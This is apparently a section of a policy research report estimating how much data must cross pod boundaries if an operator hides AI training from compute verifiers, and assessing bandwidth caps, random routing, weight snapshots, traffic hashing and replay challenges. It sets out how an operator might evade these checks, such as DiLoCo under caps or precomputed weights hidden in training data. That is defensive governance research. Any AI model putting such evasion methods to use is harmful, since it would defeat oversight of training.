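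## How much data must cross between governed and ungoverned processors

Moving the optimizer step off the governed chips would add about 33 MB/s to each chip's traffic, while moving the backward pass would add about 64 GB/s, as much as a standard host link can carry.

The data usually first crosses the host link between the governed chip and its own server. If the ungoverned processors are outside the pod, the data must also leave the pod, where the verifier may have a network tap. Ordinary inference can fill the host link but sends very little out of the pod, so a volume that is normal on the host link could be unusual in traffic leaving the pod.

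### Gradients out, weights back

Optimizer offloading sends 140 GB of 16-bit gradients to the ungoverned processors and returns 140 GB of new 16-bit weights at every step of the reference run. If the governed chips average the gradients first and each sends only its own share, as in *ZeRO-Offload*, each chip transfers 137 MB each way per step, or 33 MB/s each way over 4.1 seconds.

The size of a dense model doesn't affect this rate. Training a model with N parameters sends 2N bytes per step in each direction, and a step on T tokens takes 6NT/C seconds on chips that together perform C operations per second. The rate is therefore C/(3T) bytes per second in each direction, so doubling the batch size halves it.

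A PCIe 5.0 link can carry up to 64 GB/s each way. In *Breaking the Memory Wall*, Maurya, Ye and colleagues (2024) measured 55 GB/s each way on an H100 server using pinned memory, which is host memory reserved for fast transfers. Without pinned memory, they measured 16 GB/s out of the GPU and 9 GB/s in. At 55 GB/s, the 137 MB would take 2.5 milliseconds to transfer. NVLink-C2C carries up to 450 GB/s each way (the 900 GB/s usually quoted adds the two directions), although Lian and colleagues found that its bandwidth could drop to 50 GB/s for small transfers.

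Some systems move more data than the minimum. SuperOffload sends gradients as 32-bit numbers, which doubles the traffic, because Lian and colleagues found that sending 16-bit numbers and converting them on the CPU took about twice as long overall. Training a mixture-of-experts model also moves more data for the same amount of arithmetic, because each token uses only some of the experts but gradients are sent for all of them. Training DeepSeek-V3 at the reference run's batch size would send about 620 MB/s per chip.

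Traffic rises much more if the chips can't average their gradients. Suppose the 1,024 chips are in about 14 pods of 72, and the pods can't exchange gradients with one another. Each pod must then send a full 140 GB set of gradients to the ungoverned processors, which average the sets and return the new weights. That takes 34 GB/s each way per pod, or about 470 MB/s per chip. A 100-gigabit network link carries 12.5 GB/s, so each pod would need at least three links.

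### Activations out

Korthikanti and colleagues count 34 bytes of activations per token, per layer and per unit of width: 11 for attention, 19 for the large matrix products that follow it, and 4 for normalization. These figures are for 16-bit values, an inner block four times as wide as the layer, and one-byte masks for dropout, which randomly switches off some values during training. They exclude the attention scores, which would add another 160 bytes with 64 attention heads and sequences of 4,096 tokens.

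Llama 3.1-70B, whose shape the reference run uses, has no dropout, smaller attention data and a different inner block. These differences nearly cancel out, and the same kind of count gives about 33.5 bytes.

At 34 bytes, each token produces 34 × 8,192 × 80 = 22 MB of activations, and each step produces 89 TB, or 87 GB per chip. If governed chips run only forward passes, they finish a step in 1.4 seconds, so each would have to send about 64 GB/s. That is PCIe 5.0's theoretical maximum and more than the 55 GB/s that Maurya and colleagues measured. At the measured speed, the transfer would take 1.6 seconds, so the link would limit training speed. NVLink-C2C would have more than enough bandwidth.

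| Work that leaves the governed chips | Out per step | In per step | Out per chip | In per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only (optimizer state) | 840 GB | 840 GB | 200 MB/s | 200 MB/s |
| Optimizer step | 140 GB | 140 GB | 33 MB/s | 33 MB/s |
| Weight gradients and optimizer step | 84 TB | 140 GB | 30 GB/s | 50 MB/s |
| Backward pass and optimizer step | 89 TB | 140 GB | 64 GB/s | 100 MB/s |

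The rates hold if the ungoverned processors keep up with the governed chips, and if each governed chip receives only its share of the new weights and gets the rest from other governed chips. If the backward pass is offloaded, the operator with 54 hidden chips could keep only 27 governed chips busy, but each would still send 64 GB/s. The hidden site would need to receive 1.7 TB/s, enough to fill almost 140 100-gigabit network links.

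Wider models need less bandwidth, because a layer's activations grow in proportion to its width while its arithmetic grows with the square of the width. Doubling the width roughly halves the required bandwidth. The operator could also send only each layer's input, at about 3.7 GB/s per chip, but the ungoverned processors would have to repeat the forward pass and would gain almost nothing from the governed processors' help.

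### Inference at the edge of the pod

Inference sends far less data out of a pod because users send and receive mostly text. An appendix to Lucid Computing's design, which the company generated with Claude, estimates the most traffic that a pod of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips would need to serve a very large model. The pod could process at most about 450,000 prompt tokens per second. At 4 bytes per token, tripled to allow for encryption and formatting, that is 5 to 6 MB/s. The pod could generate about 100,000 tokens per second, or 1 to 2 MB/s.

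Images raise incoming traffic to 30–60 MB/s. A service that returns embeddings (long lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) could raise outgoing traffic to about 10 MB/s.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, reach a similar figure, about 1.4 MB/s for 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1. They also measured traffic between two servers with two A100s each. Training averaged 2 to 3 GB/s, text inference averaged about 10 kB/s, and image generation peaked at about 700 kB/s. The inference figures come from a light load, with one request every two seconds in the image and text comparison, so they are a poor guide to traffic in a busy commercial service, for which Lucid Computing's estimates are more useful.

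| Work in a 72-chip pod | Out of the pod | Into the pod |
|---|---|---|
| Text inference | 1–2 MB/s | 5–6 MB/s |
| Image-heavy inference | 1–2 MB/s | 30–60 MB/s |
| Optimizer step elsewhere, no averaging between pods | 34 GB/s | 34 GB/s |
| Backward pass and optimizer step elsewhere | 4.6 TB/s | 100 GB/s |

Sending gradients out at every step would therefore produce at least 17,000 times as much outgoing traffic as text inference. Sending activations would produce millions of times as much. A verifier could detect either with even a rough measurement of traffic volume, as long as it can see every connection out of the pod.

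Generating text for reinforcement learning is much harder to recognize this way, because the outgoing data is ordinary text and only the new weights are unusual. If a pod received all 140 GB of them every 1,500 seconds, about the length of a training step in INTELLECT-3, the average would be 93 MB/s. Sending only the changed weights, which Hu and colleagues estimate would reduce the data a hundredfold, would lower the average to about 1 MB/s, less than the rate for the prompts.

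### Honest traffic on the host link

If the ungoverned processor is the host CPU, optimizer offloading may send nothing unusual out of the pod, so the verifier has to look at the host link instead. Honest inference can produce heavy traffic on that link. For every token in a conversation, a model computes keys and values, numbers that attention reuses for each later token. Servers store them in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. When the cache outgrows the accelerator's memory, the server moves part of it to host memory and loads it back when the user returns.

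*Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) calculates when loading the cache takes longer than computing the new tokens. Suppose a request has K cached tokens and T new ones. Loading takes KB/W seconds, where B is the cache size per token and W is the link's bandwidth. Computing takes TF/C seconds, where F is the arithmetic per token and C is now the speed of one chip. Loading takes longer when

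K/T > (F/B) × (W/C).

For Llama 3.1-70B, B is 328 kB. On a reference-run chip with a full-speed PCIe 5.0 link, the threshold is about 68 cached tokens per new token. The paper's tests on H100s sustained only 15 GB/s, which would lower the threshold to 16. Real requests often exceed both thresholds. The median ratio of cached to new tokens was 100 in a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 5,000 and 10,000 in two sets of questions about long documents.

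A chip serving such requests could load data at 15 GB/s for hours, about 450 times the 33 MB/s that optimizer offloading needs. At 33 MB/s, the chip could load the cache for only 100 tokens per second.

Outgoing cache traffic can also hide the gradients. *Building py-kvcache* (2026) recorded cache transfers in both directions with two caching add-ons for vLLM, a common serving system. If a governed chip ran forward passes at full speed and stored the cache for every new token, it would send about 0.94 GB/s to the host, 28 times what it would send in gradients. High traffic on the host link is therefore weak evidence of optimizer offloading, and low traffic doesn't rule it out.

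Other legitimate uses add to the incoming traffic. Loading the reference model once transfers 140 GB, as much as the weights returned in one training step. Some servers keep a model's less-used experts in host memory and load them when needed. *InferScale* (2026), a system for personalized chatbots, can store facts about users as precomputed attention data and load the relevant ones for each request. Fetching 50 facts delayed the first word of an answer by 33 to 38 milliseconds, so an operator has little reason to avoid such transfers.

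Activations are much harder to confuse with a cache because they take 22 MB per token, nearly 70 times as much. Llama 3.1-70B keeps its cache small by sharing keys and values among groups of eight attention heads. Without that sharing, the cache would be eight times as large, but activations would still be more than eight times the size of the cache. A verifier that knew how many tokens a chip had processed could check the outgoing bytes per token, which would be better evidence than total outgoing bytes.

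### Direction, timing and balance

Maurya and colleagues measured traffic on the link between the host and the GPU while training a 13-billion-parameter model on an H100 with optimizer offloading. They accumulated gradients from two small batches before each update. During the forward pass, no data crossed the link. During the backward pass, data moved both ways because the software fetched the accumulated gradients from the host, added the new ones and sent them back. During the update, only weights moved, from the host to the GPU.

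This sequence repeats at every step with the same amounts of data, whereas cache traffic depends on what users ask for. Half of the ChatGPT turns had more than 3,200 cached tokens and a tenth had more than 30,000, so with Llama 3.1-70B a single cache load would often be about 1 to 10 GB. A regular cycle every few seconds would be unusual for a chat service, although bulk processing of similar documents might produce one.

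The ratio of outgoing to incoming data also differs between workloads. Basic optimizer offloading sends out and brings back equal amounts. A cache is usually worth storing because the server will read it more than once, so more data should come in than go out. Backward-pass offloading sends out over 600 bytes for each byte that returns. None of these ratios is proof of the workload on its own. A server that reads each stored cache exactly once would also have balanced traffic, and optimizer offloading would have unbalanced traffic if the operator compressed the gradients but not the weights.

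Power readings could help explain heavy traffic. In the cache-loading tests, GPUs averaged only 22 to 28% of their maximum power because they spent so much time waiting for data. A chip that exported activations while running forward passes at full speed would draw much more. A chip whose optimizer steps were offloaded would also draw high power, but its host traffic would be light.

Nobody appears to have tested a classifier built around these differences. Rahman and Tajdari recorded PCIe traffic in both directions and calculated its averages and variation, but they looked for repeating patterns only in power, utilization and memory. Their once-a-second readings might also miss transfers that last a few milliseconds. A counter that adds up every byte would avoid that problem. It would also be harder to defeat by spreading the transfers evenly over the step, because the reference run would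 still move about 120 TB each way in an hour.

Where the pattern is unclear, the verifier would have to inspect the data itself to distinguish gradients from a cache.

### Compression and infrequent synchronization

An operator can greatly reduce the gradient traffic between pods by using DiLoCo, a method for training over slow networks. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups average their changes. The reference model fits in one pod, so each pod could be a group.

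If the pods synchronized every 500 steps, each would exchange 140 GB every 34 minutes, an average of 68 MB/s each way instead of 34 GB/s. Storing the changes as 4-bit numbers would reduce that to 17 MB/s.

| Synchronization | Average traffic per pod, each way |
|---|---|
| Every step, 16-bit | 34 GB/s |
| Every 100 steps, 8-bit | 170 MB/s |
| Every 500 steps, 16-bit | 68 MB/s |
| Every 500 steps, 4-bit | 17 MB/s |

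Outgoing traffic is the better measure here too, because the outgoing 17 MB/s would be at least eight times what text inference needs, while the incoming 17 MB/s would be less than image-heavy inference can produce.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo with an 8-billion-parameter model that synchronized every 500 steps. Total traffic between the two servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The steady stream of traffic was replaced by regular spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s, far above the rates they measured during inference. An operator could make the spikes less obvious by spreading each exchange over a longer time. Lucid Computing's appendix cites a later version of DiLoCo that overlaps the exchange with training.

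DiLoCo reduces traffic between pods but not between chips and hosts. Each pod has its own copy of the model to update at every step. If the pod's hosts ran those updates, each chip would exchange about 470 MB/s with its host, compared with 33 MB/s when all 1,024 chips share one copy. Even 470 MB/s is only about half the traffic that storing a KV cache can produce.

Adapter fine-tuning reduces the amount of gradient data to exchange. At the reference run's batch size, exchanging gradients for a rank-16 adapter at every step would take about 150 MB/s per pod in each direction. A rank-1 adapter would need only 9 MB/s, without DiLoCo or compression.

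Infrequent synchronization and smaller adapters would do little to reduce traffic for an operator who moves the backward pass, because every token still produces its own activations. Storing all the activations as 4-bit numbers would cut the traffic from 64 to 16 GB/s per chip, if training still worked. According to Lucid Computing's appendix, the evidence for compressing activations to 2 to 4 bits comes from fine-tuning models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and nobody has shown comparable compression in large-scale pretraining. Even at 4 bits, the site with 54 hidden chips would have to receive about 430 GB/s, enough to fill about 35 network links of 100 gigabits per second each.

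## Limiting interconnect bandwidth

Training sends thousands of times as much data between pods as text inference does, so a verifier could limit how much data enters or leaves each pod. Links inside the pod would keep their full speed, because a large model needs many chips working closely together even for inference. The external link would have enough bandwidth for prompts and answers but too little for gradients. The verifier would not have to see the model, its training data or its users' messages.

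A cap on interconnect bandwidth works well against an operator who sends work to processors outside the pod, but it does nothing about work that moves from a governed chip to the CPU beside it.

### How narrow the link has to be

Scher and Thiergart worked out the first detailed version in 2024. Kulp and colleagues had already proposed manufacturing chips in fixed sets that owners couldn't easily connect to other chips, but Scher and Thiergart wanted an approach that would also work for chips already in use. In their design, a physical switch on the network equipment sets its speed to either a normal rate, such as 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or about 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), which is 125 kB/s. Cameras and occasional inspections would confirm the switch's position.

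The example uses Llama 3.1 405B. Meta mostly trained it with 128 H100s per copy of the model, so the example assumes pods of 128. A training step took 6.2 seconds, and each pod would have to send and receive about 812 GB of gradients per step, or 131 GB/s each way. A pod doing inference could read about 40,000 prompt tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, inference would need only 85 kB/s, about 1.5 million times less than training.

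Scher and Thiergart assumed that a determined operator could have pods exchange gradients once every 100 steps and compress them 100-fold, which would lower the required bandwidth to 13.1 MB/s. A cap of 125 kB/s would still slow such a run about 100-fold while leaving enough bandwidth for text inference.

The evidence for those two reductions came from small models. Exchanging updates every 500 steps worked about as well as ordinary training for a model with 150 million parameters, but less well for one with 1.1 billion. The compression results came from fine-tuning.

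Scher and Thiergart also considered pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds some of the model's layers and passes activations to the next pod. Even with an unusually narrow model and a 100-fold reduction in data sent, from compression and similar methods, the cap would allow only 1,250 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's run.

The estimate already allows for one kind of offloading, since it assumes that an unmonitored server outside the data center holds the central copy of the model and has all the bandwidth it needs. The pods are still slow because their own links limit them.

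### Tests on hardware

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a minimal version in 2026, using two A100 servers and a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each server reported its traffic every 15 seconds. The system raised an alert if the rate passed 1 MB/s or the total passed 2 GB in an hour. The hourly limit was meant to catch short bursts that fall between two readings.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a small mixture-of-experts model, and ran inference that produced text, images and video. The thresholds separated all training from all inference, except that loading a model also exceeded 1 MB/s. The thresholds also detected DiLoCo training, despite its much lower traffic. Image generation came fairly close to the limit even under a light load, so a busy image service would probably need a higher limit.

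Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard cap of 1 MB/s would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. At that rate, the 10 TB they report for ordinary training would take nearly four months to send, and the 100 GB they report for DiLoCo would take a little over a day. The ordinary run probably lasted about an hour and a half, judging by its average traffic. If DiLoCo took about as long, the cap would have slowed it by a factor of roughly 20, well short of the factor of 100 that Scher and Thiergart aimed for.

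The prototype is also easy to deceive, because the operator runs the monitoring software on its own machines. A separate device could be harder to tamper with. Amodo, a research and development company, has built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of each server in a rack. It uses a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite Amodo's prototype as further evidence that caps are practical.

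In a GB300 system, a verifier would have to limit or disconnect the network board that carries traffic between GPUs, as well as limiting the DPU. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Hardware*, each tray has one DPU for management and storage traffic, with a total capacity of about 480 Gb/s. Traffic between GPUs uses the separate network board, so limiting only the DPU would leave the main route for gradients open.

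Few people are testing such systems against a serious opponent. Milton, who runs Amodo, estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that only about 15 engineers worldwide worked full-time on AI verification in the summer of 2026. Milton also proposed that the UK's AI Security Institute try to disguise training and inference workloads in Amodo's pilot. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one side builds verification equipment and the other tries to break it. One goal is to detect network traffic above an approved threshold.

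### Random routing

Lucid Computing's 2026 design proposes a much higher cap of 1 Gb/s each way, averaged over a minute. Each pod is one rack of 72 GB200 chips, enough to serve a 6-trillion-parameter model, which the company takes as the current frontier. The company estimates that the cap is at least twice what the most demanding honest service needs.

| Design | Pod | Cap each way | Cap per chip | Time to load the reference model |
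|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 1 Mb/s | 8 kb/s | 13 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Two A100s | 8 Mb/s | 4 Mb/s | 39 hours |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s | 1 Gb/s | 14 Mb/s | 19 minutes |

To compensate for the higher cap, a router sends each incoming request to a random pod in a group of at least 100. Pods can't contact one another directly. An operator training a model too large for one pod would have to divide its layers among several, and would then struggle to get activations to the right pod.

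The company estimates the effect for a model of 60 trillion parameters, ten times the frontier size. It assumes a training state of only 8 bytes per parameter, or 480 TB, which favors the operator. The lower bound on the slowdown is

12,000 × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β).

Here 12,000 is the number of tokens per second that a pod could train on without the restrictions. S is the number of pods that together hold one copy of the model, b is the number of bytes sent between neighboring pods per token, f is the fraction of pods that can use a given message, and β is the cap in bytes per second.

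A pod has 30.5 TB of memory, so one copy of the training state needs 16 pods. Each token crosses 15 pod boundaries in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. With fourfold compression, each crossing takes about 8 kB, or 246 kB in total. Only about one pod in 16 holds the layers that a message is meant for, so the operator must send it about 16 times on average, which raises the total to 3.9 MB per token. At 125 MB/s, the pod can train on about 32 tokens per second instead of 12,000. That is about 370 times slower, which Lucid Computing rounds down to 350.

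Without compression, the slowdown would be about 1,500-fold. The company's central estimates range from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Even with a 370-fold slowdown, 10,000 capped racks would take about four years to finish a run that 440 unrestricted racks could finish in three months.

These numbers warrant caution because Claude generated the analysis, the company publishing it is developing the design, and nobody has yet built the system or red-teamed it (tested it by attacking it). The arithmetic is easy to reproduce and gives the stated result, but the assumptions are weak points, especially those about model size, memory and control of the router.

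If the operator decides which pods share a router, it could group pods that need the same messages, and random delivery within the group would no longer matter. The slowdown could then fall to a factor of about 25. To prevent this, Lucid Computing proposes that an auditor assign pods to routers at random and reassign them regularly. After each reassignment, moving a pod's share of the training state through the capped link would take 30 to 70 hours.

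### Offloading inside the pod

The estimate of 350 already includes offloading to the host. The rack's GPUs have 13.5 TB of memory, and its CPUs have about 17 TB more. If the operator used only GPU memory, one copy of the training state would need 36 pods. Using CPU memory as well reduces this to 16. The link between the GPUs and CPUs is so fast that the analysis treats the transfers as taking no extra time.

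The slowdown grows faster than the number of pods, because with 36 pods each token has more boundaries to cross and each message is less likely to reach a pod that can use it. With the same fourfold compression, the slowdown would be about 1,960 times. Letting the operator use the hosts' memory therefore makes its run about five times as fast.

A bandwidth cap at the edge of the pod can't prevent offloading within the pod, because the data never reaches the limiter. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that network taps can capture traffic either within a data center or between it and the outside world, so a verifier could place equipment further in. But even a limiter on each tray would miss transfers between a GPU and a CPU in the same tray. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted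 Defenses* lists training inside a single server, rack or pod among the activities that a verifier would want to rule out. Ruling it out would require checks other than a bandwidth cap.

The verifier can make offloading less useful by limiting memory. Lucid Computing's design gives each pod only the memory and storage that inference needs. Undeclared storage would undermine this limit, because the slowdown is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the pod's memory. Another 30 TB as fast as the CPU's memory would reduce the slowdown from 370 times to about 90. A single large solid-state drive can hold that much, but it is far slower than CPU memory, so the gain would be smaller. The company therefore wants operators to declare all local storage and inspectors to check it.

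### Offloading across the edge

The analysis also assumes the operator has unlimited computing power outside the pods. This assumption doesn't change the slowdown, because the slowdown measures how much the pods can contribute through their capped links. An operator with unlimited ungoverned processors would not need the pods.

The reference run shows how a cap would affect each kind of offloading. The table is for 72-chip pods at that run's speed and lists the traffic in the busier direction.

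| Traffic across the pod's edge | Rate needed | Compared with a 1 Gb/s cap | Compared with a 1 Mb/s cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, for the backward pass elsewhere | 4.6 TB/s | 37,000 times too high | 37 million times too high |
| Gradients and new weights at every step | 34 GB/s | 270 times too high | 270,000 times too high |
| DiLoCo every 500 steps, 16-bit | 68 MB/s | Fits | 540 times too high |
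| DiLoCo every 500 steps, 4-bit | 17 MB/s | Fits | 140 times too high |
| Full weights for reinforcement learning, every 1,500 seconds | 93 MB/s | Fits | 750 times too high |
| Changed weights only, every 1,500 seconds | About 1 MB/s | Fits | About 7 times too high |

Either cap would make it pointless to offload the backward pass across the edge. At 1 Gb/s, a pod could run forward passes on more than 200,000 tokens per second but send out the activations for fewer than six. Offloading the optimizer step would also be impractical if the pods sent full gradients at every step.

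### Models that fit in one pod

DiLoCo is a different matter, because each pod can train its own copy of the reference model and needs the outside server only occasionally.

Lucid Computing says its estimates apply only to models larger than the frontier. It adds that the router and cap would still prevent smaller runs from spreading efficiently over many pods. That appears to be wrong for DiLoCo. All the pods need the same averaged update, so it makes little difference which pod the router sends the update to, and the traffic fits under the cap.

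Faster chips would help the verifier somewhat. At the speed Lucid Computing assumes, a rack of GB200s would be ten times as fast as a pod in the reference run, so with the same batch size it would exchange updates ten times as often. DiLoCo would then need 1.4 times the 1 Gb/s cap with 4-bit updates and about 5 times the cap with 16-bit updates. A determined operator could tolerate the resulting slowdown in either case.

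A lower cap on outgoing traffic would be much stronger. Scher and Thiergart suggest separate limits for each direction. If a GB200 pod could send out only 2 MB/s, about the most it needs for text, 4-bit DiLoCo would run about 85 times slower at that batch size. Larger batches or longer gaps between exchanges would reduce the penalty. It is also uncertain how well DiLoCo works at this scale, since the largest public runs Lucid Computing found trained models with about 10 billion parameters.

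No cap can stop training that stays within one pod. At Lucid Computing's assumed speed, one rack could reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in about 13 months, and 10^26 in 11 years. A verifier can therefore rely on a cap for much larger runs, but would need other evidence to enforce a limit near 10^25.

Host offloading lets one pod train a larger model. At 8 bytes per parameter, a rack's GPU memory could hold the training state of a 1.7-trillion-parameter model. Adding CPU memory raises the limit to 3.8 trillion parameters, before counting activations. Both limits are below the 6 trillion parameters that the rack can serve, because training needs more memory than inference.

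The protection is also weaker for models only slightly larger than frontier models. For a model of 12 trillion parameters with the same width and share of active parameters, Lucid Computing's formula gives a slowdown of about 75 times instead of 370. Methods that train many pod-sized models separately and combine them could weaken the protection further, though the company says none has yet matched the quality of ordinary frontier pretraining.

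### Reinforcement learning under a cap

Reinforcement learning avoids much of the problem because the pods can generate text while hidden chips compute the updates. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, training might continue almost as efficiently as before with only 5% of the chips hidden.

The essay replies that the generating chips need new checkpoints, which a cap could make slow to upload. How slow depends heavily on the cap. At 1 Gb/s, the full weights of the reference model arrive in 19 minutes, less than the 25 minutes of a training step in INTELLECT-3. At 1 Mb/s they take 13 days, although sending only the changed weights might take about three hours. A 6-trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 13 hours to upload in full at 1 Gb/s, and its changed weights would take about 8 minutes.

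Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a stricter way to load weights. The operator would first send them to a server the verifier trusts, which would check that they belong to a permitted model before passing them on. The hidden trainer would then need approval for every checkpoint. But the verifier would also have to prevent software in the pod from accepting new weights sent as ordinary requests, and a limit on total traffic can't do that.

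### Costs to honest operators

The most obvious difficulty is loading a model. Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to load through Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mb/s link. They propose switching the pod to full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. This should weaken the limit only slightly, because the reference run would complete about 42,000 steps between openings, far more than the usual 500 between synchronizations in DiLoCo. Loading also requires only incoming traffic, so the verifier could keep limiting outgoing traffic.

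Random routing could require much more computation, because a conversation's KV cache stays in the pod that computed it. If the user's next request goes to a different pod, that pod has to process the whole conversation again. At the median ratio in the KV-offloading study's ChatGPT conversations, it would process about 100 times as many input tokens. Lucid Computing allows for the extra traffic in its cap but says the effect on performance needs more research.

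The problem would be worse for AI agents that use tools. Under this design, a pod may only receive requests and return answers. Web searches and code execution happen outside the pod, and each result comes back as a new request, usually to a different pod. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls would therefore send its growing history through the router hundreds of times.

If random routing makes stored caches mostly useless, honest operators need less host memory. The verifier could then remove some of it from the pods, making training harder with little further harm to inference performance.

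Lucid Computing expects capped pods to cause researchers problems with interactive debugging, fine-tuning, direct access to stored data and experimental code. An operator would probably keep such work on other chips, which the verifier would have to monitor in another way. Scher and Thiergart's lower cap might also block image and video generation. They suggest limiting most pods to text output and monitoring the others more closely.

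In return, operators would keep their code, weights and users' data private. The network equipment is mostly standard. If the two sides distrust each other's hardware, each could install its own limiter on the same link. Inspectors would still have to look for undeclared connections, including wireless ones, and keep watch with cameras.

Caps are also easy to remove. Scher and Thiergart see this as useful if governments later decide that large training runs are safe. But a government that left the agreement could reconnect its pods just as easily and resume training with chips it already had.

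## Recording traffic and replaying declared work

To inspect the traffic's contents as well as measure its volume, the verifier needs a record of the data sent and a way to check that the operator's declared work would have produced it.

### Why new weights have to return

An operator can compute the weight update on any processor, but a governed chip can keep contributing to training only if it has up-to-date weights. The verifier can therefore check for updated weights on the governed chip, wherever the hidden processors are. The argument has five premises.

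1. Training keeps changing the weights, and later passes need the changed ones. Reinforcement learning tolerates a delay of a few versions, but not weights that never change.
2. A chip that runs a forward or backward pass has to hold the weights it is using, even if it holds only one layer at a time.
3. If another processor computed the update, the new weights (140 GB per step in the reference run) had to enter the chip. If the chip computed the update itself, the weights in its memory changed anyway.
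4. The verifier has a record that the operator can't falsify, either of the data entering the chip or of the weights in its memory.
5. The operator has to declare where every set of weights came from.

If all five hold, hidden training changes the weights in a way that no declared work explains. A change in weights doesn't by itself prove hidden training, because honest operators also load new models. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest an origin constraint, which requires a declared training history for any model used for large-scale inference.

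The premises about training are hard to escape, except where a chip generates training data with a fixed model, as for Olmo 3.

The traffic record is a weaker check than the replay. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could encode the real model's weights in input that looks harmless, so a verifier who checks only incoming data might not recognize them. Checking the chip's memory is more reliable, because the chip has to decode the weights before it can use them.

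### Snapshots of the weights in memory

Shavit proposed a memory check of this kind in 2023. At random times, the firmware briefly stops the chip and copies the weights in its memory to storage that the operator controls. It also computes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes, and either keeps the hash on the chip or sends a signed copy to a server that the verifier trusts. The operator can't substitute other weights later, because their hash wouldn't match. The random timing prevents the operator from swapping in decoy weights just before a snapshot.

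In Shavit's example, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so the reference run's 1,024 chips would produce about 100 a day, or 29,000 over the 283 days the run needs to reach 10^25 operations. An inspector needs only one snapshot from late in the run. For an operator with 100,000 chips, Shavit estimates that 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching, within 30 days of its end, a run that reached twice a limit of about 10^25 operations.

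For each snapshot, the operator has to supply a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order and a series of saved checkpoints. The verifier picks two neighboring checkpoints, repeats the training steps between them, and checks that the resulting weights W′ are close enough to the recorded weights W:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

If the host runs the optimizer, the checkpoints have to include its optimizer state.

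An operator might try to make hidden work pass the replay. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that ignores the gradients and overwrites the weights with values computed in advance, which the operator has hidden in the training data. A replay would reproduce the result perfectly, although other processors had done the real training. To prevent this, the verifier could require the code to have the structure of gradient descent:

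W(i+1) = W(i) + u(g(1), …, g(i))

Here g(i) is the gradient of the loss at step i, and u is the update rule. The verifier runs each part of the code separately, limits u to a short program, and can replace the operator's backward pass with one it knows to be correct. The operator would then need to find data or a loss function whose gradients produce the precomputed weights. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such defenses are heuristic and that new attacks may defeat them.

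Snapshots have practical problems too. The firmware has to find the weights, which different programs store in different places, and the verifier has to trust the firmware. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

### One challenge from capture to verdict

Network taps can collect evidence without relying on the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Secure Gateway Device" for the edge of a data center. The device hashes all traffic entering or leaving and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. The hashes commit the operator to that data, because altered data would no longer match them.

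Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* shows how taps could fit into a complete system. An ordinary inference request would go through it as follows.

1. The request passes the tap, the chips process it, and the answer passes the tap on its way out. The tap hashes packets in groups and doesn't identify individual requests.
2. An optical splitter gives the operator and the verifier identical copies of the hashes. The operator recomputes them to confirm that the tap sends nothing else.
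3. The operator stores the original data and writes a manifest that matches hashes to pieces of work.
4. At some later time, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to an isolated set of computers inside the data center.
5. The operator supplies the original data, the manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the computation.
6. The operator, the verifier and a third party each have a computer there that they trust. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, reruns the work and checks that the rules allow it.
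7. If the computers agree, both sides receive a verdict, which may contain nothing except the challenged hashes.

The trusted computers can be simple because they can pass the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary accelerator. They can do this without revealing the result the operator claimed, so the accelerator can't fake a match.

If the operator can't produce data with the right hash, the challenge ends early and the operator fails outright. If the rerun gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate. If the trusted computers' results don't match each other, the two sides also investigate, and no verdict is released from the room.

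A single hash may cover tokens from several answers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets of one token each. If two answers have 120 and 70 tokens, one hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, so the operator has to reproduce both. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster would need to store at most 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center.

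Suppose a pod declared as an inference service sent activations to a hidden site. The tap would hash them like any other traffic. If the verifier challenged one of those hashes, the operator would need to show declared inference that produced exactly that data, but no such inference would exist.

Incoming weights are harder to judge because users can send almost anything, but the weights affect the pod's output. If a pod generated text for reinforcement learning with undeclared weights, a rerun with the declared weights would give different results. Replay could therefore detect the undeclared weights even when the amount of outgoing traffic looks normal.

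### How many challenges are enough

If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 challenges when 0.1% of records are false. The chance of detecting at least one false record is 1 − 0.999^3,200, or about 96%. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, as long as there are many more records than challenges.

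| Share of records that are false | 100 challenges | 3,200 challenges | 32,000 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 93% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 27% | 96% |

The top row is for the operator with 54 hidden chips, who could keep 27 of the 1,024 governed chips busy with forward passes. If every governed chip produced the same number of records, 2.6% of the records would be false.

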